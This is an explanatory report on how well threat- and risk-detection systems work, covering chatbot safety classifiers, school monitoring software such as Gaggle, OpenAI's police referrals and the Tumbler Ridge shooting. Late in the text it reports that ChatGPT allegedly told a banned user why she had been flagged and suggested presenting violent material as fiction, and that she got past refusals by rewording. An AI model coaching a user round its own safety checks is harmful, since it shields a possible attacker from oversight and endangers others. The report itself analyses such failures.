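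One member of Zeng's team also read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found that four (14%) were abusive, though none was a threat. If that rate held for all the unflagged messages, the detectors would have found only about one in 16 abusive messages. The sample is tiny and came from a small part of the collection, so the true rate could be very different. Still, the check suggests that a detector can have respectable precision while missing most of what it is meant to find.

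### Searching for missed cases in 20,000 sessions

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched much more thoroughly for missed cases. They looked for talk of suicide and self-harm in conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Much of the study's method also applies to violent threats, though its percentages don't.

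Ash has a safety classifier that scans what users write and displays crisis resources when it detects a risk. To find out what this classifier missed, the researchers took 20,000 random sessions from users who had agreed to share their data. They had a language model judge each session four times. Clinicians then read the sessions that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
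|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judgments out of four needed for a flag | 1 | 3 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicide or self-harm risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The researchers raised the threshold in December because the September setting produced more flags than the clinicians could review. The share of reviewed sessions that contained a real case rose from 16% to 51%, although the two months may have differed in other ways.

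Clinicians found 80 real cases that the safety classifier had missed. Nobody checked the 456 sessions that it had caught, but even if all of them were real cases, it caught only about 85% of the real cases among the sessions the judge flagged.

In 77 of the 80 missed cases, Ash had given the user crisis resources in its own replies, so the researchers count only three failures. That count makes sense if the aim is for the user to receive help. But a company that scans for violent threats usually wants its staff to know about them. For that purpose, the 80 missed cases matter more than the three, because staff aren't alerted when the chatbot replies well.

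Detection can depend heavily on context. In one missed case, a user had made up a code of shapes and colours for self-harm, with different colours for different levels of danger. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier did not flag it, but Ash interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources. A keyword filter would have missed it too. People planning violence could invent a code just as easily.

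Since the judge could also miss cases, clinicians read another 600 sessions chosen at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the software had decided. They found six real cases, all of which the judge had flagged at the December threshold. It had also flagged five sessions without a real case, so its precision was 54.5% and its false-positive rate was 0.8%. If real cases were a hundred times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 1%.

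A sensitivity of six out of six sounds perfect, but with so few cases the true figure could be as low as 54%.

### The rule of three

In all six of those cases Ash had given crisis resources, so the clinicians found no complete failures among the 600 sessions. The 3/n limit used earlier for false alarms, known as the rule of three, applies here too. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n random sessions is (1 − r)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing none, researchers set that chance to 5%:

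(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 600 sessions, the upper limit is 3/600, or 0.5%.

A limit of 0.5% is high relative to the number of real cases, which made up only 1% of the sample. The rule by itself would allow Ash to fail in a large share of the sessions where somebody was at risk. It also assumes that the sample is random and that the clinicians recognised every case they read.

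In a second check, the researchers looked at sessions just below the December threshold. In September, 318 sessions had received only one or two flags out of four, too few to count in December. None of them turned out to be a complete failure, which puts the upper limit on the rate of complete failures in that group at 3/318, or about 0.9%. Checking these sessions is efficient because they are more likely to contain a real case than sessions chosen at random. The random sample is still necessary because this check can't find cases that the judge scored at zero every time.

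### Violent messages in delusional chat logs

Among these researchers, only Moore and colleagues looked for violence against other people. Their 19 participants' logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots combined. The researchers labelled a user's message as violent if it explicitly expressed thoughts, desires or plans to harm others. This definition covers both a passing wish to hurt someone and a detailed plan, so the label identifies worrying text but does not predict violence.

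Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted the definition, using the three messages before it as context. For most categories in the study, a message counted if it scored at least 7. For categories concerning harm, the researchers required at least 9, because they preferred missing some messages to including wrong ones.

Even at that strict setting, many of the flags were wrong. The model flagged 133 messages as violent. Two of the researchers read them all and confirmed 82 (62%). They also confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts (85%). The researchers had revised their instructions to the model many times to help it distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

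The 51 wrong flags amount to roughly one in every 3,800 user messages, if users wrote about half of all the messages. At the five billion messages a day assumed earlier for ChatGPT, the same rate would produce about 1.3 million false flags daily. The true number might well be lower, because ordinary users probably write less about secret enemies and supernatural powers than these 19 people did. But they also write fewer genuinely violent messages, which lowers precision.

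To test the labels more broadly, the researchers had three people label each of 560 examples spread over all 28 categories. On these subjective categories, the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. Kappa was 0.57 between the model and the majority human label, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was 0.61 among the human labellers.

Half of the 560 messages in the same test were ones the model had already flagged, and the other half were random. Over the whole set, the model appeared to catch 96% of the messages that the human majority had marked. In the random half, it caught 19 of 25, or 76%. The flagged half can't include any messages the model missed, so counting it makes the model's sensitivity look higher than it is.

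For violence, the random half contained only ten messages. The study therefore gives a useful estimate of the precision of violence flags but practically none of their sensitivity. Moore and colleagues recommend using their tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human review.

Ash's replies had made up for most of its classifier's misses, but the chatbots in these logs discouraged violence after only about 17% of the confirmed violent messages. Most of the chats were with the old GPT-4o model.

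### Precision on test sets and on live traffic

An audit on live traffic can also give a very different precision from a prepared test of the same classifier. On 16 November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card, a document describing how a model was built and tested, for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The card reports separate evaluations for a prepared test set and for live use. Its error rates for images can't be used for written threats, but the difference between the two kinds of evaluation applies to text as well.

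ROOST offers free safety software that includes the new classifier. Its *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says the card explains why precision can be very different on real traffic than on examples kept aside for testing. The main reason is the base rate, which also explains why the classifier for violent posts in the previous section fell from 74% precision on a balanced test to an estimated 2% on the posts as collected. The false-positive rate may change as well, because people upload kinds of innocent pictures that the test left out.

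Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be right, and reviewers would be spared a lot of distressing work. But the doubling alone doesn't show what share of flags would be right, since it could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

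The results from two companies that tried the classifier early can't be compared directly. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The first figure leaves out less certain flags, while the second counts only bans, and a company might not ban a user even when a flag is right. A third company couldn't use either figure to predict results on its own service.

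An overall figure can also hide large differences between groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the test set, the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It adds that researchers have found demographic disparities in text moderation too. A threat scanner might misread a dialect, or the blunt phrasing of someone writing in a second language, and an average over all users wouldn't show it.

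### What an audit of violent threats would need

An audit of violent threats would first have to define them and apply the same definition to every detector it compares. Zeng and colleagues show that results are hard to interpret when the rules differ. Reviewers should also record separately whether the text threatens someone and whether it contains signs of a plan, because bans and police referrals have different standards.

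The hardest part of an audit is finding what the scanner missed. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a real threat, and a company wants to show that its scanner misses fewer than a tenth of them. Missed threats would then have to occur in fewer than one conversation in 100,000. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to read 300,000 random conversations without finding a missed threat. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for a year. A large company could afford this. If reviewers were looking for plans that occur in one conversation in a million, they would have to read 30 million conversations, which would take some 1,200 people a year.

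A cheaper audit would focus on conversations where misses are likely. Reviewers could read those that scored just below the threshold, as the clinicians did for Ash, and those that a different detector flagged. Even a crude word list would help, because it makes different mistakes from a language model. Reviewers would still need a smaller random sample to look for messages that every detector misses, such as those written in a private code.

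Testing a scanner on known cases would help even more. If it caught 30 out of 30 real threats, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 10%. The cases would have to come from another source, because a scanner tested only on threats it had already caught would always get a perfect score. For its image classifier, OpenAI used material from past cases held by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as Rodriguez and colleagues describe. For violence, the closest equivalent is probably the chats that police obtain during investigations. These would overrepresent people who attacked someone or whom others reported, so the measured sensitivity might not apply to threats that led to neither an attack nor a report.

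The reviewers should have experience assessing threats, and they should see the whole conversation but not the scanner's output. At least two should read each conversation, and the audit should report their level of agreement (kappa), because trained readers often disagree about violent text.

The conversations also need to come from the service being scanned. In the study of abuse aimed at chatbots, the share of conversations containing harassment ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this difference appeared in users' first messages, before the chatbot had replied, so it mainly reflected who used each model or what they had come to try. Precision measured on one chatbot's users could therefore be badly wrong for another's. The sample should also include the later parts of long conversations, because insults and threats rose from 0.84% of first messages to 1.25% of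 twelfth messages.

Privacy makes auditing harder. The Ash audit used only people who had agreed to share their chats, and somebody hiding a violent plan seems unlikely to agree. Sampling everyone would solve that problem, but strangers would then read hundreds of thousands of private conversations, nearly all of them innocent, to check a system that people already criticise for invading privacy. The company would reduce the harm by removing names, keeping the text on its own servers, and letting outside experts verify a small part of the work instead of repeating it.

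The auditors would have to match conversations with later police and court records to learn whether the scanner also identifies future attackers. They would need those records for users the company flagged but never reported, and for a sample of users it never flagged.

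## Records of scanning systems in use

American schools were scanning students' writing for signs of danger long before ChatGPT existed. Public school districts must answer public records requests, so outsiders can sometimes find out what happened after the software raised an alarm.

Many school districts use a product called Gaggle. Fortune (2025) published an Associated Press and Seattle Times investigation of how it works. An algorithm scans what students search for or write and sends a screenshot of anything worrying to Gaggle's reviewers. If they think it might be serious, they alert the school. If they see imminent danger, they phone a school official, and in the rare cases when nobody answers, Gaggle may ask the police to check on the student.

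Gaggle combines keyword filtering with machine learning. Before the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, introduced it, the technology director told the school board that it looked for words such as "suicide", "bomb" and "gun" and also used AI and human moderators to check pictures and attachments, according to the Lawrence Journal-World. Gaggle says its newer models also detect concerns that contain no obvious keywords. Its published totals combine all these methods, so it's impossible to tell from them how many mistakes come from the word list.

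### Two scanners on the same students

The Lawrence school district turned on Gaggle in November 2023 and kept its old content filter running. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* gives results for both systems over the first few weeks. The old filter reported 546,572 "simple keyword detections". Gaggle reported 408 detections, and 188 of these went to school staff as alerts, including nine in the most urgent category.

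Nobody could have used the old filter's output to find a student in danger, because checking it at ten seconds a match would have taken about 1,500 hours. But those numbers overstate the difference between the two systems. The filter's figure counts every match, while Gaggle's reviewers had probably removed most of their software's flags before the district saw anything. According to Gaggle's *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025), its reviewers looked at about 18 items in the 2024–25 school year for every incident they passed on. If that ratio applied in Lawrence, the software flagged some 3,400 items to produce the 188 alerts. The keyword filter would then have flagged about 160 times as many items as Gaggle's software, rather than the 1,300 times implied by the 408 detections.

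The old filter may also have searched for more kinds of content. The district's spokesperson said that a large majority of the filter's matches were false because it couldn't determine context, but gave no count. The figures also leave out any dangers that either system missed.

Even 188 alerts caused problems for the district. The superintendent apologised to staff who had received them outside working hours, and some of the mental-health workers on the contact list had not been trained. One alert, on 1 December, led to a brief lockdown at a high school. The district said the system had "worked as intended", although officials concluded that the student involved had not made a threat.

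### How many alerts were non-issues

The best error figure for Gaggle also comes from Lawrence. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of ten months of the district's records. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues. Homework caused over 200 of the false alarms.

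Precision was therefore a little over one-third, even after Gaggle's reviewers had screened the alerts. If the reviewers dismissed 17 of every 18 items, as they did nationally, only about one in 50 of the items the software flagged mattered to the school.

A precision of one-third is far higher than the figure calculated earlier for finding people who plan attacks, but Gaggle also looks for much more common problems, including suicidal thoughts, bullying, drug use and nudity. The analysis doesn't give a separate figure for violent threats, and precision for those could be well below one-third.

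Some of the mistakes had nothing to do with danger. The school called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had mistakenly detected nudity in their pictures. Another student said that Gaggle had flagged her because a friend's college essay she edited contained the words "mental health". District officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

Other alerts count as errors only under the school's definition. *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, published by Budington, contains the district's reply to a request for records on how well the software works. According to the reply, Gaggle's less urgent alerts cover material that poses no immediate threat, including "graphic, violent, or sexual stories". An alert about a student's horror story is therefore correct by Gaggle's definition, even though the story is not a concern for the principal who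 has to read it.

Some false alarms do little harm. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, welcomed alerts in less serious cases because they gave her a reason to meet students she didn't know. A mistaken alert in such a case leads to an awkward conversation. In Tennessee, a misread joke can have much worse consequences, because a law passed in 2023 requires that any threat of mass violence against a school be reported to the police immediately.

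The district also told Budington that it had no audits of the software's effectiveness or bias, only a summary of the number and categories of alerts it had received. Gaggle declined to answer fully, citing its intellectual property, and pointed to a survey in which 95% of its users said it helped keep students safe from threats. They also reported that student-safety software had helped prevent a median of one suicide for every 200 students over two years.

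Gaggle's own estimate is much lower. The Associated Press's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* (2025) reports that the company claims to have helped save 1,088 lives in 2024–25, when it monitored about six million students. That is about one student in 5,500 that year. Over two years, the survey's rate would be roughly 14 times as high. Nobody can check either number, because nobody knows which students would have died without the monitoring.

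Students sued the Lawrence district in 2025, alleging unconstitutional surveillance. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* reported that the district has since switched to similar software called ManagedMethods. The two-thirds figure may not apply to the new product. When the students requested records about the switch, the district didn't produce them, and a federal judge ruled that it had broken the state's open-records law, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*. The judge later ordered the district to pay about $113,000 in the students' legal fees and costs, the Lawrence Journal-World reported. Neither ruling settles whether the scanning was lawful.

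### Why alert counts vary so much

Alert counts differ widely between districts. In Vancouver, Gaggle issued alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, about 10% of enrolment. At the district's arts school, the share was about one in four, perhaps because students there write more fiction. One of them had to see the principal because of a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Polk County in Florida has more than 100,000 students, but its school safety programme received fewer than 500 Gaggle alerts in four years, according to Lurye. Per student, that is around 80 times fewer alerts a year than in Vancouver. Differences in how often students were in trouble are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The safety programme may have received only the most urgent alerts, or the district may have chosen narrower settings.

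The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. This ratio doesn't measure how many alerts were correct, because officials can hospitalise someone over a false alarm or respond to a correct alert without hospitalisation.

Gaggle's national totals for 2024–25 show how much each stage removes:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
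| Items the software analysed | 6.9 billion | |
| Items people reviewed | 8.7 million | 0.13% |
| Incidents sent to districts | 482,203 | 5.5% |
| Emergency phone calls | 26,855 | 5.6% |

If several items belonged to the same incident, reviewers kept more than 5.5% of what they read. The table shows Gaggle's decisions but not what the schools found, so an error rate can't be calculated from it.

Gaggle seems to have sent a larger share of items to human reviewers in the past. The company claimed that it analysed 28 billion items between 2018 and 2023 and flagged 162 million of them for review, according to News From The States. That is 0.58%, more than four times the recent share. Better software might explain the fall, but so might a higher threshold or a change in what the company counts as a review. We would need to know how many real cases each version of the software missed to tell these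 explanations apart.

The largest gap in all the school records is that they don't show missed cases. A Vancouver counsellor told reporters that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm but that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". These workarounds probably make the software less sensitive the longer a school uses it. The Associated Press reported that a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from such monitoring.

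Other vendors have cited single successes as evidence. Social Sentinel, an older service, flagged a student's tweet threatening to shoot a professor over an early exam. The student said he had intended no harm. The company's Margolis cited the incident to Education Week (2019), but also acknowledged that school shootings are rare and instead stressed the company's work on suicide and self-harm.

School software now scans conversations with chatbots too. Securly, one of Gaggle's competitors, analysed nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 districts from December 2025 to February 2026. It identified about one in 50 as a sign of possible violence, cyberbullying or self-harm, according to Education Week (2026). That is about 24,000. Without a follow-up like the one in Lawrence, we can't tell how many involved a student at risk.

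Gaggle also monitors students' conversations with ChatGPT and Google's Gemini through their browsers. Two scanners may therefore check the same message, one for the school and one for the chatbot company. The school's reviewers can ask a teacher who knows the student, which OpenAI's reviewers normally can't do.

### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI's announcement of 30 October 2026 is much less informative than the records from Lawrence. Rijo points out that it gives the number of referrals in the third quarter, more than 200, but not the countries or agencies involved, the kinds of threat, the resulting arrests or charges, or the number for any earlier quarter. OpenAI supports its statement that referrals help disrupt violent plots by linking to news reports of two cases, one in Brazil and one in Florida. The company chose these cases, so they can't show how the other 200 or so referrals turned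 out.

ChatGPT had between 1 billion and 1.2 billion weekly users in the second half of 2026, so OpenAI referred roughly one in every five or six million users during the quarter, or about 15 a week. If people and ChatGPT produce five billion exchanges a day, as assumed earlier, OpenAI made one referral for every 2.3 billion exchanges.

Gaggle made nearly 4,500 emergency calls per million students in a year. At its third-quarter pace, OpenAI would refer fewer than one user per million in a year. These rates depend heavily on what each company looks for and whom it contacts. They don't measure the same thing, because Gaggle's calls go to schools and cover suicide risk as well as violence.

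At the worldwide homicide rate, a billion people would suffer about 12,700 killings in three months. Even if every user in OpenAI's 200 referrals had been about to kill somebody, the referrals would equal less than 2% of those deaths. Most of the other killers probably wrote nothing in ChatGPT that OpenAI could have detected.

The same 200 referrals would be a lot if the only aim were to find mass shooters. At the American rate for 2025, a billion people would include about 15 mass public shooters in a quarter. Even if OpenAI had identified all 15, more than 90% of its referrals would have been wrong by that standard. But OpenAI also refers people who threaten relatives or individual strangers, so this is not an estimate of its precision. A company would have to say what its referrals are meant to find before anyone could judge whether 200 is a lot.

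OpenAI publishes more detail about the requests it receives from governments. *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, along with 620 requests for other data and 28 emergency requests. OpenAI made more referrals on its own initiative in one quarter than it received requests for content in the preceding half-year. If referrals usually include what the user wrote, the police may now receive more ChatGPT conversations through OpenAI's own referrals than through agency requests.

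OpenAI also published how often it gave data to governments in the second half of 2025. It disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests and 62 of 75 requests for content. A similar table for referrals could show how many reports each country's police received and how many they pursued.

The company also made 126,597 child-safety reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. The difference is partly due to the law, which requires American companies to report child sexual abuse material they find. Threats are also harder to judge, because a reviewer has to guess what the writer will do, whereas an abusive image is itself illegal.

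### The October safeguards

In the post announcing the automatic endings and account pauses, OpenAI also said it is restricting what ChatGPT tells people about past mass attacks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack, describe how the attacker obtained weapons or compare in detail the harm that different attacks caused.

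These limits apply to everyone, whatever their age or reason for asking, so OpenAI doesn't have to work out which users are dangerous and can't mistake an innocent person for a dangerous one. But historians and journalists also get less detail.

When recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that people could misuse. OpenAI is working to apply the stricter limits to anyone its software predicts is under 18, even without such signs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that adults whom the software wrongly treats as teenagers can confirm their age through a verification company. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, and the company is working on similar alerts for account pauses.

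The new measures will make future referral counts harder to interpret. If ChatGPT ends a worrying conversation early, the user may have revealed less for a reviewer to read, and referrals could fall without any improvement in accuracy. Referrals could also rise if staff look more closely at an account after a series of ended chats.

### How many flags people can read

Referrals also depend on how many conversations staff have time to read. OpenAI called its reviewers a "small team" in August 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that must search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

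A backlog can delay a correct flag until it is too late to act on. Suppose 10,000 flags arrive each week and staff can read 8,000. After ten weeks, 20,000 are waiting, and a new flag at the back of the queue will wait two and a half weeks. If someone writes on Monday about an attack planned for Friday, staff will not read the message in time, even if the software flags it correctly. Reading the most serious flags first helps, but only if the software ranks them well.

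The school figures allow a rough estimate of the staff that thorough review would need. Gaggle's reviewers looked at 8.7 million items in a year for about six million students, or nearly 1.5 items per student. At the same rate, 1.2 billion ChatGPT users would generate about 1.7 billion reviews a year, which would take some 14,000 full-time staff even at one minute per review. A search limited to violence would need fewer, but probably still more than a small team unless the threshold was very strict.

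*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models. This work is separate from safety review, so it doesn't mean that more people are checking flagged conversations.

The company's priorities also affect what staff find. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation while some users were losing touch with reality in long conversations with ChatGPT. They were not yet searching for self-harm or psychological distress, so a low count of those cases from that period would mainly reflect the lack of searching.

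### What the referral count leaves open

In the invented examples below, OpenAI makes 200 referrals in a quarter. A "real case" means a user who planned serious violence and wrote about it to ChatGPT.

| Explanation | Real cases | Flags | Flags read | Correct referrals | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and staff are accurate | 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 90% | 90% |
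| The threshold is too high | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 180 | 90% | 6% |
| There are too few readers | 3,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 120 | 60% | 4% |
| Staff report people too readily | 40 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 10% | 50% |

If OpenAI published how many flags it raised and how many it read, outsiders could recognise the shortage of people to read them. But the first and last rows would still look identical, since both have 5,000 flags, all read, and 200 referrals. Outsiders would need the outcomes of those referrals to tell a system that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong. A company that discovered the shortage might also raise the threshold for flagging, which would clear the backlog without finding more of the real cases.

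OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report early in 2027, with updates every six months. The first will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo notes that the announcement lists no specific measures. These would be the most useful:

| Missing figure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Flags, and the number of users they concern | The share of users whom the software singles out |
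| Flags that staff read, and the time taken | The backlog and the delay |
| Flags that staff dismissed | The software's precision by the reviewers' own standard |
| Bans, appeals and successful appeals | The minimum number of mistaken bans |
| Referrals by country and kind of threat | What the company is trying to find |
| What the police found in each case | How many referrals had support from other evidence |
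| Threats found in random unflagged chats | The software's sensitivity |

Appeal figures would give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. Suppose OpenAI banned 1,000 users, 100 of them appealed and 40 won. At least 4% of the bans would have been mistaken, and if the people who appealed were typical, the true share would be 40%. But users who know they broke the rules may be less likely to appeal, and others may not bother because they can open an account elsewhere.

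The outcomes of police referrals are even harder to interpret, because an officer who finds nothing hasn't shown that the user was harmless. Some police forces may not have time to investigate a referral. A useful report would therefore keep "investigated and found nothing" separate from "not investigated" and "outcome unknown".

Outsiders can run limited tests for missed cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, describes tests on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating and received no parental alerts. The alerts did not work as parents would expect on these accounts, though results could differ on accounts with a longer history. Testing how the system handles violent threats in the same way would be much riskier, because a convincing fake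 threat could send police to the tester's home.

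## Individual cases: a missed attack, arrests and mistaken alarms

Court filings, company letters and press reports describe what happened to a few people after scanning software flagged their messages. OpenAI hasn't published the outcomes of its referrals, so outsiders can trace what followed a flag, including any police involvement or attack, only in cases like these. Some of the details are claims from lawsuits that no court has tested.

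### The account OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, took two guns from her home and killed her mother and 11-year-old brother, according to authorities cited by The New York Times (2026). She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's systems that scan for misuse, including the furthering of violence, had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Mother Jones (2026) reports that the account contained long descriptions of scenarios involving gun violence. One lawsuit alleges that the system flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond,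 2026). If that phrase was the name of a category, the category may have covered much besides planning, so the flag doesn't necessarily mean that the software had found a plan.

Staff then read the conversations. They had to determine whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. The reviewers found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required before referring a case to the police.

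The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI employees had debated calling the police and that company leaders had decided against it. OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events, according to Mother Jones.

The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force. Complaints filed in September 2026 allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. One complaint alleges "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that chief executive Sam Altman ratified it. The legal phrase means that the plaintiffs believe the claim but don't know it first-hand.

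Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that public relations played no part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he disputes who made the decision and why, but doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a call.

After the attack, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had to weigh the risk of violence against privacy, and the company told the Wall Street Journal that unnecessary police involvement could distress users and their families. Both concerns are reasonable, given how many flags are false alarms. A threat-assessment specialist in American law enforcement was less sympathetic, telling Mother Jones that organisations worry about making a wrongful report, talk themselves out of reporting, and are left with a documented concern about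 someone who may go on to kill.

### A threshold that required imminent harm

The attack came eight months after the ban, so it probably wasn't imminent in June 2025. OpenAI could have applied its rule correctly and still failed to report a future killer. Schildkraut, Martaindale and Greene-Colozzi found that perpetrators of American mass shootings spent an average of about ten months on research and planning, in the cases where the preparations could be dated. A rule that requires imminent harm excludes most of that period, when the police would have the most time to act.

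OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so staff can refer a user who hasn't spelled out a target, a means and a time. O'Leary told Solomon that under these criteria, the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. But the standard still includes the word "imminent", so staff must now be interpreting that word more broadly.

It is unclear when the criteria changed. O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI began refining them with outside experts "several months ago". Global News asked OpenAI for the date but had received no answer when it published its report. If the new criteria took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including this one. In March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Solomon had since asked OpenAI to reassess whether any message it had flagged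 in the past year should be referred to the RCMP.

The letter doesn't include the number of other banned accounts that would meet the new criteria. The old threshold looks like an obvious mistake if there are only a handful, but if there are thousands, nearly all of their owners have presumably hurt nobody, and the decision in June 2025 was harder than it seems now.

### The banned user came back

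After the ban, she opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising people who return after a ban, including those it removed for violent activity, but the system didn't detect her. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public, and then passed it to the police.

That sequence suggests that staff found the account by searching for her name, though the letter doesn't say so. If they did, and OpenAI had her name from the first account, it could have run the same search in June 2025. A name alone is a poor identifier, because many people can share it and a returning user can give a false one. But wrongly matching someone to a banned account does relatively little harm if it only leads a reviewer to check.

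Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, published the first public account of both sets of chats in September. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. Follman reviewed large parts of the chat history and found long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. The attacker was still using ChatGPT on the day of the attack.

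Follman also reports that she told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot allegedly explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account and suggested presenting violent material as fictional or hypothetical. It sometimes refused her requests, but she got around some of the refusals by rewording what she had asked.

If she presented her plans as fiction, she exploited an exception that protects novelists. A good scanner has to let most violent fiction through, because flagging all of it would produce an enormous number of false alarms. A reviewer who knew about the first account would have had reason to read the same fiction with suspicion, but OpenAI lost that context by failing to connect the two accounts.

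Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what staff did about it. The company declined to answer.

### The lawsuits and the fight over the chats

Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Altman apologised to the town that month for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. Thirty more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. The provincial government had announced in July that it would sue, and said on 21 September that it had filed its lawsuit in California.

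The province's case centres on the failure to notify the police. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the case repeats the allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected their review team's advice. The province had asked OpenAI for the chats, and the company had refused.

OpenAI wants the earlier lawsuits dismissed in California and argues that they belong in British Columbia. In its motions, the company says the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, gun regulation and schools, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). The motions concern where to hold the trials, but OpenAI may also be hinting at a defence on the facts, since its list includes other institutions that might have stopped the shooter.

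On 3 December, a federal judge in California ordered that the shooter's ChatGPT conversations be released on 8 December, with narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had asked the court to seal all of them, but the judge found that it hadn't shown sufficient reason, particularly as the press had already reported many of the conversations. The release will exclude conversations about weapons and explosives while the two sides work out a proposal for sealing them.

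Readers of the chats will already know about the attack, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. A fairer way to test OpenAI's decision would be to mix the June 2025 conversations with similar ones from flagged users who harmed nobody, then ask threat assessors who don't know the outcomes to pick out the dangerous users. If the assessors couldn't tell them apart, stricter instructions to reviewers would have helped little.

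OpenAI is fighting a separate demand from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, who asked the company in February for its policies, its practices and the chatbot's exchanges with the shooter. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company didn't comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order.

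The commissioner is mainly investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its replies, and whether those replies could influence behaviour. Even so, the policies could help outsiders understand the referral decision, because a chat log alone doesn't show the software's score for a message or the reviewers' comments on it.

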